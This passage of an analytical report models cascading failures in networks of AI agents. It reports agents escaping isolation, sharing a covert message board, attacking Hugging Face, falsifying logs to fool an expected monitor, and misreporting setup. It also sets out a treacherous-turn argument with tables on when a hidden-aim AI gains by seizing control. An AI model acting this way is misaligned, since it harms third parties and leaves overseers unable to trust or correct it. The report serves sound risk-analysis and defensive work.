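In one test, a researcher asked an agent called Ash to log each time it checked a file and to watch whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported that the setup was complete. In another, Ash was to compare notes with an agent called Flux. The chat system labelled Flux's own messages in a way that led Flux to treat them as coming from a copy of itself. Flux began posting its source code publicly to compare it with its supposed twin's. Ash correctly identified the mistake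 but did not step in, and Flux sorted out the confusion after about six minutes.

The longest exchange lasted at least nine days. A researcher had told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. The two designed a protocol for coordinating agents and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Flux also set up a scheduled job to check for new messages indefinitely.

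Each message in this cascade triggered exactly one reply because the instruction required it, so the branching ratio was one with no variation, and the chain could not die out by chance. It was long, at 60,000 tokens or about the length of a short novel, but involved only two agents.

The idea for the test came from an earlier exchange that seemed endless and alarmed the agents' owner, who shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. Anyone estimating a branching ratio from that chat log would have mistaken the effect of the person's prompts for a chain reaction among the agents.

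Shapira and colleagues looked for ways in which agents can fail, and a single example is enough to show that a kind of failure is possible. They selected eleven cases to describe, so the cases can't show how common each size of failure is. People also started most of the agents' actions, so the results are weak evidence of what a group of agents would do unattended.

### An experiment that would answer the question

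None of these studies measures, over many runs, how much harm a single fault causes. An experiment could simulate a company in which several hundred agents order stock, answer customers and pay suppliers with invented money. In each run, researchers would plant one fault in a randomly chosen agent and compare the result with fault-free runs from the same starting point. The severity of the incident would be the additional money lost. Because language models' outputs vary from run to run, researchers would need several fault-free runs to measure how much the company's results fluctuate without a fault.

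The researchers would also count how many other agents acted directly on the planted error. The average count is λ, and 1,000 runs would estimate it to within about 0.06. They would then change the coupling, for example by varying how often an agent must check a message against an independent source before acting on it, and estimate λ again. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that researchers have to measure such a ratio for each deployment, because limited capacity, repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold for spread.

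If the branching model is right, a clear gap in the losses should appear only when λ is well above one. A gap when λ is below one would point to another mechanism, such as agents that act only after several others have. Experimenters should plant the same flaw in every agent in some runs, to include common-cause failures. Each run should continue until the agents stop reacting, so that a step limit does not create an artificial cutoff.

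If collapses are as rare as the one in 1,000 in Watts's simulation, a researcher would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. It would take less computation to save the state of a run whenever an error has reached, for example, ten agents, and continue from there many times. The probability of a collapse is then the chance that an error reaches ten agents multiplied by the chance that it goes on to cause a collapse.

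The results would still depend on which faults researchers plant. An outdated but plausible notice may reach every agent, while an absurd one may stop at the first. To forecast incident sizes from the experiment, researchers would have to plant many kinds of fault and weight each by how often agents make that mistake in ordinary use.

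## How have cascades among AI agents run outside research studies?

In 2026, two large groups of AI agents interacted without researchers planting errors among them, and both left records that outsiders could study. One group talked on a website called Moltbook. The other worked inside OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

### Attention on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Agents post in topic communities, vote and comment on each other's posts, and reply to earlier comments. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected about 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments written by about 185,000 agents up to 6 October. They fitted power laws to three quantities and compared two of them with earlier results for people on Reddit.

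| Quantity | Tail exponent on Moltbook | How much rarer at ten times the size | Tail exponent on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on a post | 2.22 | 17 times | 1.7 to 1.9 |
| Posts in a community | 1.54 | 3.5 times | no comparison |
| Subscribers to a community | 2.40 | 25 times | 1.86 |

The fit for comments covers only posts with at least 100 comments. Even among these posts, a lognormal or a power law with an exponential cutoff fits better than a pure power law. Data from the launch period alone did follow a pure power law, with an exponent of about 2.0, so a study that stopped in February could have reached a different conclusion about the tail.

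A community gathers its posts over months from agents that arrive for many reasons, and no post has to trigger the next. The 1.54 is therefore weak evidence of a critical branching process, even though it is close to that process's exponent of 1.5. The 2.22 matches the exponent that Venkatesh and Cui reported for cascades of work in their experiments, but this is probably a coincidence, since the two studies count different things and neither data set follows a pure power law.

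The shape of the threads is better evidence about how they grow. In a critical branching process, a thread with four times as many comments would typically have a longest chain of replies twice as long and twice as many comments at its widest level. De Marzo and colleagues' estimates imply that on Moltbook the chain is only about 15% longer and the widest level has about 4.6 times as many comments. The longest chain in a typical thread has three comments. Threads grow large because many agents answer the original post, and the site can show posts with more votes to more agents. This is closer to the herding in Hashemi and colleagues' song experiment than to a chain of failures. However, the analysis leaves out threads of 100 comments or more because some of their records are incomplete.

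Those large threads make up 0.49% of posts but hold about 62% of all comments. Votes were even more concentrated in the site's first 12 days. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every account has the same amount and close to 1 if one account has nearly everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that a tenth of the agents received nearly half of the incoming interactions in a snapshot from 2 February.

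Nobody knows how much of the activity on Moltbook came from agents acting by themselves. De Marzo and colleagues cite the security company Wiz, which found that about 17,000 people controlled the site's 1.5 million registered accounts and that the site could not check whether an account was autonomous. Spam bots flooded 0.8% of the posts with about ten million comments, roughly half of the comments collected. De Marzo and colleagues removed these posts before fitting their curves, but their filter relies on repeated text and a small number of authors, so it would miss spam with varied text from many accounts. Half of the accounts that Price and colleagues tracked were active for less than two and a half minutes. Hou and Ji regard Moltbook as a hybrid of people and AI because people wrote the agents' instructions.

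Attention, like the amount of coordination in Venkatesh and Cui's experiments, doesn't measure harm. De Marzo and colleagues warn that misinformation could reach the whole population through the best-connected agents, since even a weakly contagious claim can persist in networks with such unequal connections. Their data don't test this, because an agent that replies to a claim has not necessarily believed it or acted on it.

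### The July attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tests in which an agent must break into software through one specified flaw. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them came to share a message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from a copy of the board and about 1,300 agent logs. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

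The ExploitGym team estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw does not allow a break-in. Agents given impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Most of those that later attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that they hoped to learn how OpenAI would score their work.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first agents in the logs start running |
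| 8 July, by 17:00 | Some agents exchange messages on a first board |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | Another agent starts what becomes the main board |
| 10 and 11 July | More sets of agents start running |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | One agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, from about 06:00 | The share of the board's agents in the attack climbs steeply, from about 20% to over 90% |
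| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out those that remain |

Wijk and colleagues count 533 agents as active on the board during the attack, and over 90% of them took part. The total of 700 is larger, probably because it covers several days and includes preparations such as searching for Hugging Face logins.

### Where the cascade models fit

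The 1,200 agents on the board were at most about 6% of all the agents OpenAI launched, so the outbreak was small by that measure. The board and the attack spread in different ways, so a single branching ratio cannot describe both.

The board's growth looks more like a common-cause failure than a chain reaction. In the three hours after the first message, 53 agents posted, and in the next three hours 23 more did. If each newcomer had brought in more than one other, growth should have accelerated at this early stage. Agents mostly found the board on their own while searching a software service they all used. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model, and many had the same kind of impossible task, so it is not surprising that they looked in the same place.

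Several agents independently had the idea of a message board. The founder of the main board did not know that others had started one about five hours earlier. The earlier board never grew as much, which resembles a cascade that dies out early even though its branching ratio is above one. But it used a different method of leaving messages, so it may simply have been harder to find.

Shutting down one message board did not keep agents from using another. Agents had used an earlier board in June, which OpenAI erased on 6 July after heavy traffic from agents caused an outage. OpenAI restarted its tests the next day, and agents were exchanging messages again within 20 hours of the first run in the logs.

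The attack was a cascade, because hundreds of agents changed course after reading what one had found. In the simple epidemic model, a final share of 90% corresponds to a branching ratio of about 2.6. That figure should not be taken literally, because a branching process with that ratio would need about six rounds to reach 480 agents. Here one agent found the method, another repeated it and posted the result, and hundreds followed. Everyone could read the same board, so one post could trigger hundreds of agents directly, much as an error from the central agent did in Xie and colleagues' star-shaped groups. In such an arrangement, the size of a cascade depends mostly on how many agents are running and reading when the message appears.

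Other ideas on the same board spread much less. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox for replies, and no other agent ever wrote to it. Five hours later a different agent created one, apparently without knowing of the first, and others copied the idea. By the end of 13 July the board held more than 19,000 mailbox messages. At least 96 agents falsified entries in their own activity logs. At least 19 adopted a way of signing messages to prove who had written them, though it appeared only on 13 July, when most agents had already stopped. Some of these cases fall between an ignored message and near-universal uptake, but they are too few and too different to form a size distribution.

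The board also carried warnings, which simple cascade models do not include. On 9 July one agent urged another to try something that might permanently crash the second agent's run. The second agent agreed, announced the test and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents posted increasingly firm messages telling everyone not to repeat it. That evening an agent called off a different risky experiment after its volunteers fell silent. Seven agents had stopped running in the preceding five minutes, the most in any five-minute interval over 16 hours, though Wijk and colleagues did not confirm that the experiment was the cause. Shared information limited these losses but did little to limit the attack. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but agents rarely held back.

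### Where they don't

OpenAI launched more agents while the attack was spreading, so part of the rise in activity came from new arrivals, unlike in a sandpile. The new agents joined the attack quickly, but their arrival alone doesn't explain why the share of agents taking part rose from 20% to over 90%.

Unlike grains in a sandpile, the agents also gave each other work. An agent on the board could pick a recruit, explain a job and argue when the recruit hesitated. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When Wijk and colleagues traced the work of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received tasks that originated with this coordinator, sometimes through intermediaries. Assignments mattered less for the attack itself. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour in their reasoning, while 97 mentioned an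 interest in the scoring program.

Coordination can keep a cascade going when simple triggering would not. Before its run ended, the agent that founded the board sent its notes to a successor with the same task and a much larger budget. The messages on the board also outlasted the agents that wrote them, so the spread could restart after dying down. After 13 July, a later wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the signing scheme.

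Wijk and colleagues don't know why so many agents stopped early on 12 July, but the cause wasn't a lack of recruits. Two sets of agents with different starting times stopped together, which suggests that some outside process, unrelated to how the attack spread, shut them down. The agents were also losing interest because they had found nothing at Hugging Face that helped them cheat. It is impossible to say how far the cascade would have gone if they hadn't stopped then.

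People had far more time to intervene than during the Iberian blackout. About 21 hours passed between the first successful file access and when most agents stopped. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI detected unusual activity only on 19 July and then connected it to Hugging Face. OpenAI didn't stop the attack in time because nobody there had noticed it, so faster reactions to alarms would not have helped.

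The incident was enormous by the number of agents involved, about 700. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that the damage at Hugging Face included the agents running their own code in 41 production server processes. IBTimes UK adds that the agents exposed limited private data, but OpenAI reported no effect on customer data or the availability of services. A record based only on money lost or customers cut off might omit this incident or list it as small.

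These counts are approximate. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their logs cover a little over 90% of the activity on the board, and they reconstructed the times of individual actions. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including for the figure of 700, and caught these agents making mistakes. The logs also cover only agents that used the board. Estimating the chance of a similar outbreak would require knowing how many others looked for a board and failed to find one.

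### Attacks and outages since October

Reports of AI-assisted attacks multiplied in October 2026, but most describe one person using many agents rather than agents triggering one another. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* cites a Reuters report that one criminal had used AI agents to break into more than 100 companies. It also cites Microsoft's announcement that a hacker had used an AI tool called ARTEX in attacks on hundreds of organizations. If the attacker starts every break-in separately, the number of victims depends on the number of weak targets and the attacker's budget, and the branching ratio could be zero even with hundreds of victims.

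An attack through the software supplier ConnectWise came closer to a cascade, because access to one company opened a route to others. Blaze Media's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) reprints an FBI post about the attack. According to the post, attackers used ARTEX to compromise ConnectWise in October, then tried to log in to the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 organizations further down the supply chain. The post doesn't give the number of successful logins. Calculating a branching ratio would require that number and the number of further organizations that each successful break-in exposed.

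Unrelated failures can look like a cascade, as they can in a utility's outage log. In November, outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, and Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligent AI was responsible. According to IBTimes UK, the causes were a network-capacity problem at Microsoft, a router installation at the aviation agency and a software bug at the bank. Mullin himself described the outages as unrelated.

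## How large can a cascade get as AI systems become more connected?

The attack on Hugging Face spread through a message board shared by about 1,200 agents, so it could not easily spread beyond them, although OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. A cascade can also stop long before it reaches every connected agent if each one triggers too few others. Connecting AI systems more closely can increase both the number of agents a cascade can reach and the number that each agent triggers.

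### Two limits on size

Below the critical point, the branching ratio λ sets the cutoff, and adding parts doesn't change the cutoff if λ stays the same. *Transitions in non-conserving models of Self-Organized Criticality* simulates a system in which each overloaded cell passes a share of its load to each of four others. Below a critical share of about 0.2255, avalanche sizes depended on how close the share was to that value and did not change when the number of cells rose sixteenfold. By the fitted formula, raising the share from 0.20 to 0.22 makes the cutoff about ten times as large.

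At the critical point only the size of the system limits a cascade. Physicists describe this with finite-size scaling:

P(s; N) = s^(−α) G(s/N^D)

P(s; N) is the probability of a cascade of size s in a system with N connected parts, and α is the tail exponent. The cutoff is proportional to N^D, so D determines how fast it grows with the system. G is a function, the same for every N, that stays roughly constant while s is far below N^D and drops towards zero beyond it. Researchers test the formula by simulating systems of several sizes and plotting s^α × P against s/N^D for each. If the formula is right, all the curves coincide.

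The sandpile does not follow this formula neatly. Yadav, Quadir and Jafri (2022), in *Finite-size scaling of critical avalanches*, suggest a tail exponent of 1, whereas Lübeck and Usadel found 1.293. At an exponent of 1, each tenfold range of sizes contains the same number of avalanches. A larger pile has more of these ranges, so each contains a smaller share of the avalanches, and even small avalanches become a little rarer.

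### A shrinking share of a growing system

In a fully mixed network, any part is equally likely to trigger any other. *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold*, by Ben-Naim and Krapivsky, derives the largest size, m, that a critical outbreak of disease can reach in such a network of N people. With a tail exponent of 1.5, the average size of all outbreaks up to m is about √m. Once m people have caught the disease, each new case infects fewer others, so the branching ratio has fallen from 1 to 1 − m/N. Outbreaks with that ratio average N/m cases. The two averages agree when √m = N/m, which gives m = N^(2/3).

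In a system of 1,000 parts, the largest cascades reach about 100 parts, and both averages are 10. In a system of 1,000,000 parts, the largest reach about 10,000, and both averages are 100. When the system grows 1,000-fold, its largest cascades grow 100-fold, so their share of it falls from 10% to 1%. In Ben-Naim and Krapivsky's simulations of populations from a thousand to a billion, the average outbreak grew as population size to the power 0.334, close to the one-third this argument predicts.

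The argument also applies when λ is within about N^(−1/3) of one. For 1,000 parts the range runs from about 0.9 to 1.1, and for 1,000,000 parts from about 0.99 to 1.01. According to *Solution of an infection model near threshold*, the separate peak of very large outbreaks first appears within this range. The table gives the approximate size of the largest cascades.

| Branching ratio | 1,000 parts | 1,000,000 parts |
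|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 190 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1.05 | 100 | 94,000 |
| 1.5 | 580 | 580,000 |

A supercritical cascade that takes off reaches a fixed share of the system, whatever the system's size. At λ = 1.05, a pilot project with 1,000 agents would look critical, with no visible gap between small and large cascades. With a million agents, about one cascade in 11 would reach some 94,000 agents, and almost all the others would stay far smaller.

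According to *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, the chance that an outbreak becomes an epidemic equals the share of people the epidemic reaches, even when some people have many more contacts than others. If epidemics reach 30% of a network, 70% of outbreaks die out early, so a run of small incidents is poor evidence that λ is below one.

### Networks where a critical cascade can span everything

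The shrinking share depends on the cascade running out of unaffected parts, and on any part being able to directly affect any other. In a grid-like network, where each part affects only its neighbours, a critical cascade can span the whole system. In a sandpile, for example, grains can leave only over the edge, so some avalanches have to reach it.

*Nonstationary but quasisteady states in Self-organized Criticality* (2023) simulates a sandpile without a fixed edge and finds that the cutoff in avalanche size grows as about N^1.38, where N is the size of the pile. A pile 1,000 times as large has a cutoff about 14,000 times as high. The cutoff can grow faster than the pile because avalanche size is the number of topplings, and one cell can topple many times in an avalanche. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) therefore measures an avalanche's area, the number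 of different cells that toppled, separately from its size.

Reinfection also affects cascade size in a fully mixed network. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky find that the largest critical outbreaks grow in proportion to N if people can catch the disease again as soon as they recover, because recovery replenishes the supply of people to infect. An AI agent that remembers a correction would be immune to the same error, but one that restarts with an empty memory could accept it again.

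### Catastrophes beyond the cutoff

If a catastrophe requires a tenth of all connected agents to fail together, the largest critical cascades are just big enough to cause one in a fully mixed network of 1,000 agents. In a network of a million, they are ten times too small, and Ben-Naim and Krapivsky call outbreaks beyond the cutoff practically impossible. A catastrophe in the larger network would probably require a branching ratio above one or a flaw that many agents share. Either would tend to leave a gap in size between the catastrophe and the smaller incidents.

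However, a failure doesn't always have to reach a fixed share of the network to be catastrophic. The faulty CrowdStrike update crashed less than 1% of Windows machines but disrupted every airline in the Fortune 500. If 10,000 agents failing in the wrong places could cause a disaster, a critical network of a million agents could produce one, but a network of 1,000 would be too small.

### Cutoffs in the agent experiments

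In Venkatesh and Cui's experiments, the largest cascade grew as about N^0.85, where N is the number of agents, so it was about 34 times as large with 64 times as many agents. This exponent lies between 2/3, the value for a critical outbreak with immunity, and 1, the value for an outbreak without immunity.

The workload and the number of possible actions also grew with the number of agents. By the paper's formula, a group of eight received 5 tasks and a group of 512 received 105, and the 20-step limit allowed the larger group 64 times as many actions. Venkatesh and Cui point out that 0.85 is close to 0.82, the rate at which the largest value in a sample from a pure power law with their exponent grows with sample size. But their fitted curves have a cutoff, and if that cutoff were fixed, the largest value would hardly grow after passing it. If their measurements are right, the cutoff must have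 risen with group size. Their published cutoffs come from fits that pool all group sizes, so they don't show this directly.

The cutoffs do vary by layout. For delegation in planning tasks, the fitted cutoff was 36 subtasks in a chain, 43 in a hierarchy, 48 in a star and 61 in a mesh, where agents have many direct links. For whole cascades across all tasks, it rose from 23 events in a chain to 61 in a fully connected group. It is plausible that cutoffs rise with connectivity, because an agent with more links can pass work to more others, but these numbers come from the same suspiciously regular set of fits as the exponents.

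The cutoff for whole cascades also varied with the model behind the agents. It was 9 events with Qwen 2.5 7B (the weakest model tested), 30 with Llama 3.1 70B, 44 with Qwen 2.5 72B and 57 with GPT-4o-mini, which also solved the most tasks. If errors travel along the same chains as work, records from weaker agents could understate how far errors spread among stronger ones, even in the same layout.

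### Records from a less connected time

In some models, making the system larger changes only the cutoff in the distribution of cascade sizes. *Self organized criticality in an improved Olami-Feder-Christensen model* (2010) simulates earthquakes on grids 32, 48 and 64 cells wide. The tail exponent stayed at about 1.22, while the cutoff rose with the size of the grid.

Suppose the same happens with incidents among AI agents. An insurer records 10,000 cascades while companies keep their agents in groups of about 1,000. The sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5 and an exponential cutoff at 100 agents. Companies then connect the groups until the cutoff reaches 10,000 agents, with the exponent unchanged, and the insurer records another 10,000 cascades.

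| Agents involved, at least | Cutoff at 100 | Cutoff at 10,000 | No cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 110 | 850 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 170 | 320 |
| 10,000 | effectively zero | 9 | 100 |

The worst cascade would typically involve about 400 agents in the early record and about 23,000 in the later one. Fitting the right curve to the early data would give a chance of less than one in ten million that a cascade reaches 1,000 agents, but in the later record the chance is about one in 60. The average cascade grows from about 9 agents to about 90. The share of cascades with fewer than ten agents falls only from 80% to 70%, so someone watching everyday incidents might not notice the change.

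Ignoring the cutoff would cause the opposite error, because a pure power law predicts 100 cascades of at least 10,000 agents, which is 11 times too many. The insurer needs to know where the cutoff is now and how fast it is moving, and it can learn this only from an estimate of how companies connect their agents.

### How connected are AI agents now?

Microsoft says that Agent 365, its platform for managing agents, holds more than 50 million agents, according to Infobae's *El plan de Microsoft ya suma 50 millones de agentes IA* (2026). Techzine's *Everyone works with AI agents, but who controls the agents?* covers a Salesforce and Deloitte survey in which companies with more than 1,000 employees used 12 agents on average and expected to use 20 by 2027. The two figures probably count different things, since it would take more than four million companies of that size, with 12 agents each, to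 reach 50 million.

The number of links between agents matters more for cascades than the number of agents, and surveys suggest that there are still few links. In the Salesforce and Deloitte survey, companies had integrated only 27% of their applications with each other. Inc. Russia reports another Deloitte survey, in which about 15% of 501 executives described large-scale, coordinated use of several agents. Sostav's *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* reports that 9% of more than 1,300 executives surveyed by the consultancy TCS had agents that could safely coordinate work across different applications. Companies that sell AI services ran or sponsored these surveys, but they have little reason to understate adoption.

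The links are multiplying, though. Techzine's *Multi-agent systems set to dominate IT environments in 2026* reports that workflows with several agents grew by 327% on the data company Databricks' platform, though they may have started from a small number. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) cites a forecast that the number of AI agents worldwide will grow about 100-fold between 2026 and 2036. If all of them belonged to one fully mixed network at the critical point, the largest cascades would become about 22 times as large, but the share of all agents they reached would fall to about a fifth of what it was. Most incident records so far come from the early stage of this growth, when agents were poorly connected.

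*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A common-cause failure in one of these families could affect many agents at once, even if they aren't linked, and neither cutoff would limit it. In the TCS survey, 90% of executives said that being able to work with different models mattered to them, but only 7% had a company-wide plan to keep working through a change of AI provider.

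### What would hold the cutoff down

Human checkpoints lower the branching ratio, λ. If λ is 1.2 and reviewers stop a quarter of the errors that pass between agents, λ falls to 0.9. In a network of a million agents, the largest cascades shrink from about 310,000 agents to about 190. Reviewers must catch the errors that matter, and λ stays at 1.2 if they approve messages without reading them.

Companies seem to be adding checkpoints back. In a VentureBeat survey, 56% of organizations with autonomous agents let them make some changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. The figure was 75% a month earlier, according to *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026). A drop that large in one month may partly reflect a change in who answered.

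Rate limits give people time to act. At the critical point, a cascade that is still running after t rounds has typically affected about t² agents. If each round takes a minute and an engineer needs half an hour to respond, the cascade has reached about 900 agents by then. If a rate limit stretches each round to ten minutes, it has reached about ten. Slowing the agents tenfold reduces the damage about a hundredfold, provided that someone notices the cascade and can stop it. Trading halts also give people time to act, but they briefly stop the cascade instead of slowing it.

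Merging the agents' work at the right moment can also help. Venkatesh and Cui's rule for forcing merges lowered the cutoff without changing the shape of the distribution of mid-sized cascades. Merging at fixed intervals also cut useful work short.

Government agencies recommend similar limits. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, published joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance lists cascading failures across networks of agents as one of five kinds of risk, according to Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security*. TechInformed reports that the agencies advise organizations to start with low-risk tasks and not to give agents broad or unrestricted access.

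Isolating groups of agents reduces N. If a company splits a million agents into 1,000 separate groups of 1,000, a large cascade at λ = 1.5 reaches about 580 agents instead of 580,000. But the separation has to be nearly complete. If each affected agent has a one-in-300 chance of passing the failure to another group, a large cascade starts about two cascades in other groups, and about 58% of those become large. Each large cascade then causes about 1.1 others, so the groups together behave like a supercritical network.

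## Would an AI that hides its aims leave a gap in the record?

Coupling can leave a gap in incident sizes even if every agent is trying to do its job. An AI that wants something its overseers would forbid could also leave a gap, because it might avoid any misconduct serious enough to expose it until it was strong enough to win. The record would then show small slips followed by one very large event.

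### The treacherous turn

*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives the classic version of this argument. In his story, a driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a military drone fires at civilians. Investigators blame errors of judgment, engineers build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general system in an isolated environment, where it behaves better as it gets smarter. They release it, and it turns on them. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which the AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes without warning once it is strong enough.

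The accident statistics in this story are correct, but extrapolating from them is a mistake because skill makes accidents rarer and planned attacks more likely to succeed.

Bostrom warns against reading the idea too narrowly. An AI might expect its developers to replace it with a system that has similar goals, and so not mind being shut down. It might even malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who examine it, so that they trust the next system more. The record would then contain a middle-sized incident with the wrong cause. In another variant, an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor behaves well until it becomes clever enough to think of putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain. Until then it has no hidden plan, so even a perfect audit of its past would not find one.

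### When acting pays

Suppose an AI gains G if a forbidden act succeeds and loses L if the act fails and its overseers find out. Doing nothing is worth zero. If the chance of success is p, acting pays on average when p·G exceeds (1 − p)·L, which means

p > L / (G + L)

In the invented example below, an AI that gets caught always loses 100 units, everything it could expect from staying in service.

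| Act | Gain | Chance of success it needs | Its chance while weak | Its chance once stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exaggerating how well it did a task | 1 | 99% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Stealing $1 million of computing time | 10 | 91% | 60% | 85% |
| Taking control of the company | 900 | 10% | 0.01% | 20% |

The weak AI only exaggerates its results, while the stronger one also tries to take over the company. Neither steals the computing time, because the gain is too small to justify the risk of exposure. As a result, no incidents fall in the middle of the severity range.

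However, the AI in this example tries to take the company when it has only a 20% chance of success, so four in five attempts would fail. Overseers would probably notice a failed takeover, which would be a middle-sized or large incident. An AI with much to gain and little to lose therefore gives plenty of warning. The single successful strike in Bostrom's story also requires an AI that is willing to wait.

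The simple rule leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose G and L are both 100 and the AI expects its chance of success to reach 95% later. Acting then would be worth 95 − 5 = 90 on average, but only if it still has the same aims.

| Chance that its aims survive | Value of waiting | Chance of success it needs to act now |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 90.5% |
| 50% | 45 | 72.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 54.5% |

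If it could not wait, an AI hiding its aims would act whenever its chance of success was above 50%. An AI that expects to keep its aims waits until it is nearly certain of success, so it leaves few failures in the record. But one that expects its developers to retrain it next month acts when its chance is only slightly above 50%.

### Attempts never made and incidents nobody recorded

A record with no mid-sized incidents can mean that none happened. In the example, the AI never steals the computing time, so there is no theft for an investigator to find. The record is therefore accurate, but it is a misleading guide to future incidents.

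A gap in the record can also mean that incidents happened and someone or something hid them. The smooth insurance record has 1,000 losses, of which 90 are between $100,000 and $1 million and ten are larger. If agents concealed 80 of those 90, the insurer would count 20 losses of at least $100,000 and ten of at least $1 million. The curve would look almost flat between those amounts, even though the full record has no gap. If an audit found the missing 80, the curve would be straight again.

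Large sums of money are hard to hide because someone misses them, but an agent that copies itself to a server it shouldn't use may cost nobody anything. Concealment is therefore more likely to leave a gap in the record when severity is measured by, for example, the number of computers an AI controls than when it is measured by money lost.

Incidents can also be missing from the record because nobody looked for them. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reports that OpenAI agents began using an obscure German wiki page as a message board in May 2026. Anyone could have read the page, but a separate team of researchers found it only months later, with about 18,000 messages on it, some about ways to cheat on evaluations.

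### Why some attempts would show

Early systems will probably misjudge their chances of success. If one agent in 1,000 overestimates its chances by enough to act, a population of 10,000 agents produces about ten attempts. If the true chance of success is 1%, there is about a 90% chance that all ten fail and overseers get their warning. If the true chance is 20%, the probability that all ten fail drops to about 11%.

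The agents that act first are those with the most inflated estimates, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize. Experienced bidders allow for this by bidding less. A capable AI that knew it was one of many could likewise discount its own estimate, so this source of warnings may disappear as systems improve.

The argument also assumes that the agents err independently, but copies of one model may not. Suppose all 10,000 share a single estimate, and that estimate is too high one time in 1,000. The average number of attempts is still ten, but usually there are none and occasionally there are 10,000 at once. This restores the gap even if the agents never communicate.

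A clean record is also weaker evidence against hidden aims when agents share their errors. Suppose overseers think there is a 10% chance that their 10,000 agents are hiding forbidden aims, and that they would notice any attempt. If errors are independent, agents with hidden aims would make no attempts in only about one case in 22,000, so a clean record lowers the probability of hidden aims from 10% to about one in 200,000. If the agents share an estimate, overseers would expect a clean record whether or not the agents had hidden aims, so the probability barely changes.

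AIs that can't afford to wait could also cause incidents of moderate severity. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that waiting is risky for an AI with unusual goals, so systems may try to seize power while they are less capable than people expect. *Preparing for a warning shot*, on the same forum, argues that because companies often retrain and replace models, a model that expects to lose its values before it could win might make a clumsy or partial attempt. A commenter on *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* adds that a system that cares mainly about the near future might do something destructive right away, in a way that people could survive.

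Bostrom's successor variant is a reply to the point about retraining. If the next model will have the same aims, the current one loses little by being replaced, so it can wait. Evidence from the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face suggests that some agents already act for a group. Wijk and colleagues found agents that ruined their own chances of completing a task to get information for others. Agents like these could wait, but their experiments also produce visible failures, since several of the volunteers crashed or ended their own runs.

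Copies could restore the gap more directly by coordinating to stop rash members of the group from acting. The July agents had the beginnings of such a system, in which they told each other to hold off or vetoed plans. One agent asked the others for consent to email a data set's owner and request access, but dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulating a real person. The objection was ethical, but a group could use the same procedure to avoid exposure. The system wasn't reliable, though. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then went ahead when nobody answered.

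### What the July agents hid, and from whom

Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have reported that some language models recognize tests and mention this in their reasoning. This makes good behaviour in tests less informative about behaviour elsewhere, though recognizing a test is not evidence of a hidden aim.

The July agents thought hard about how OpenAI would evaluate them but reached the wrong conclusion. After reading the published paper on their test, they concluded that a scoring program would search their logs for cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such program. The agents could have obtained a perfect score by submitting the answers they had illegitimately worked out within hours. Instead, they attacked another company for information about the program they expected and tried to falsify their logs to get past it.

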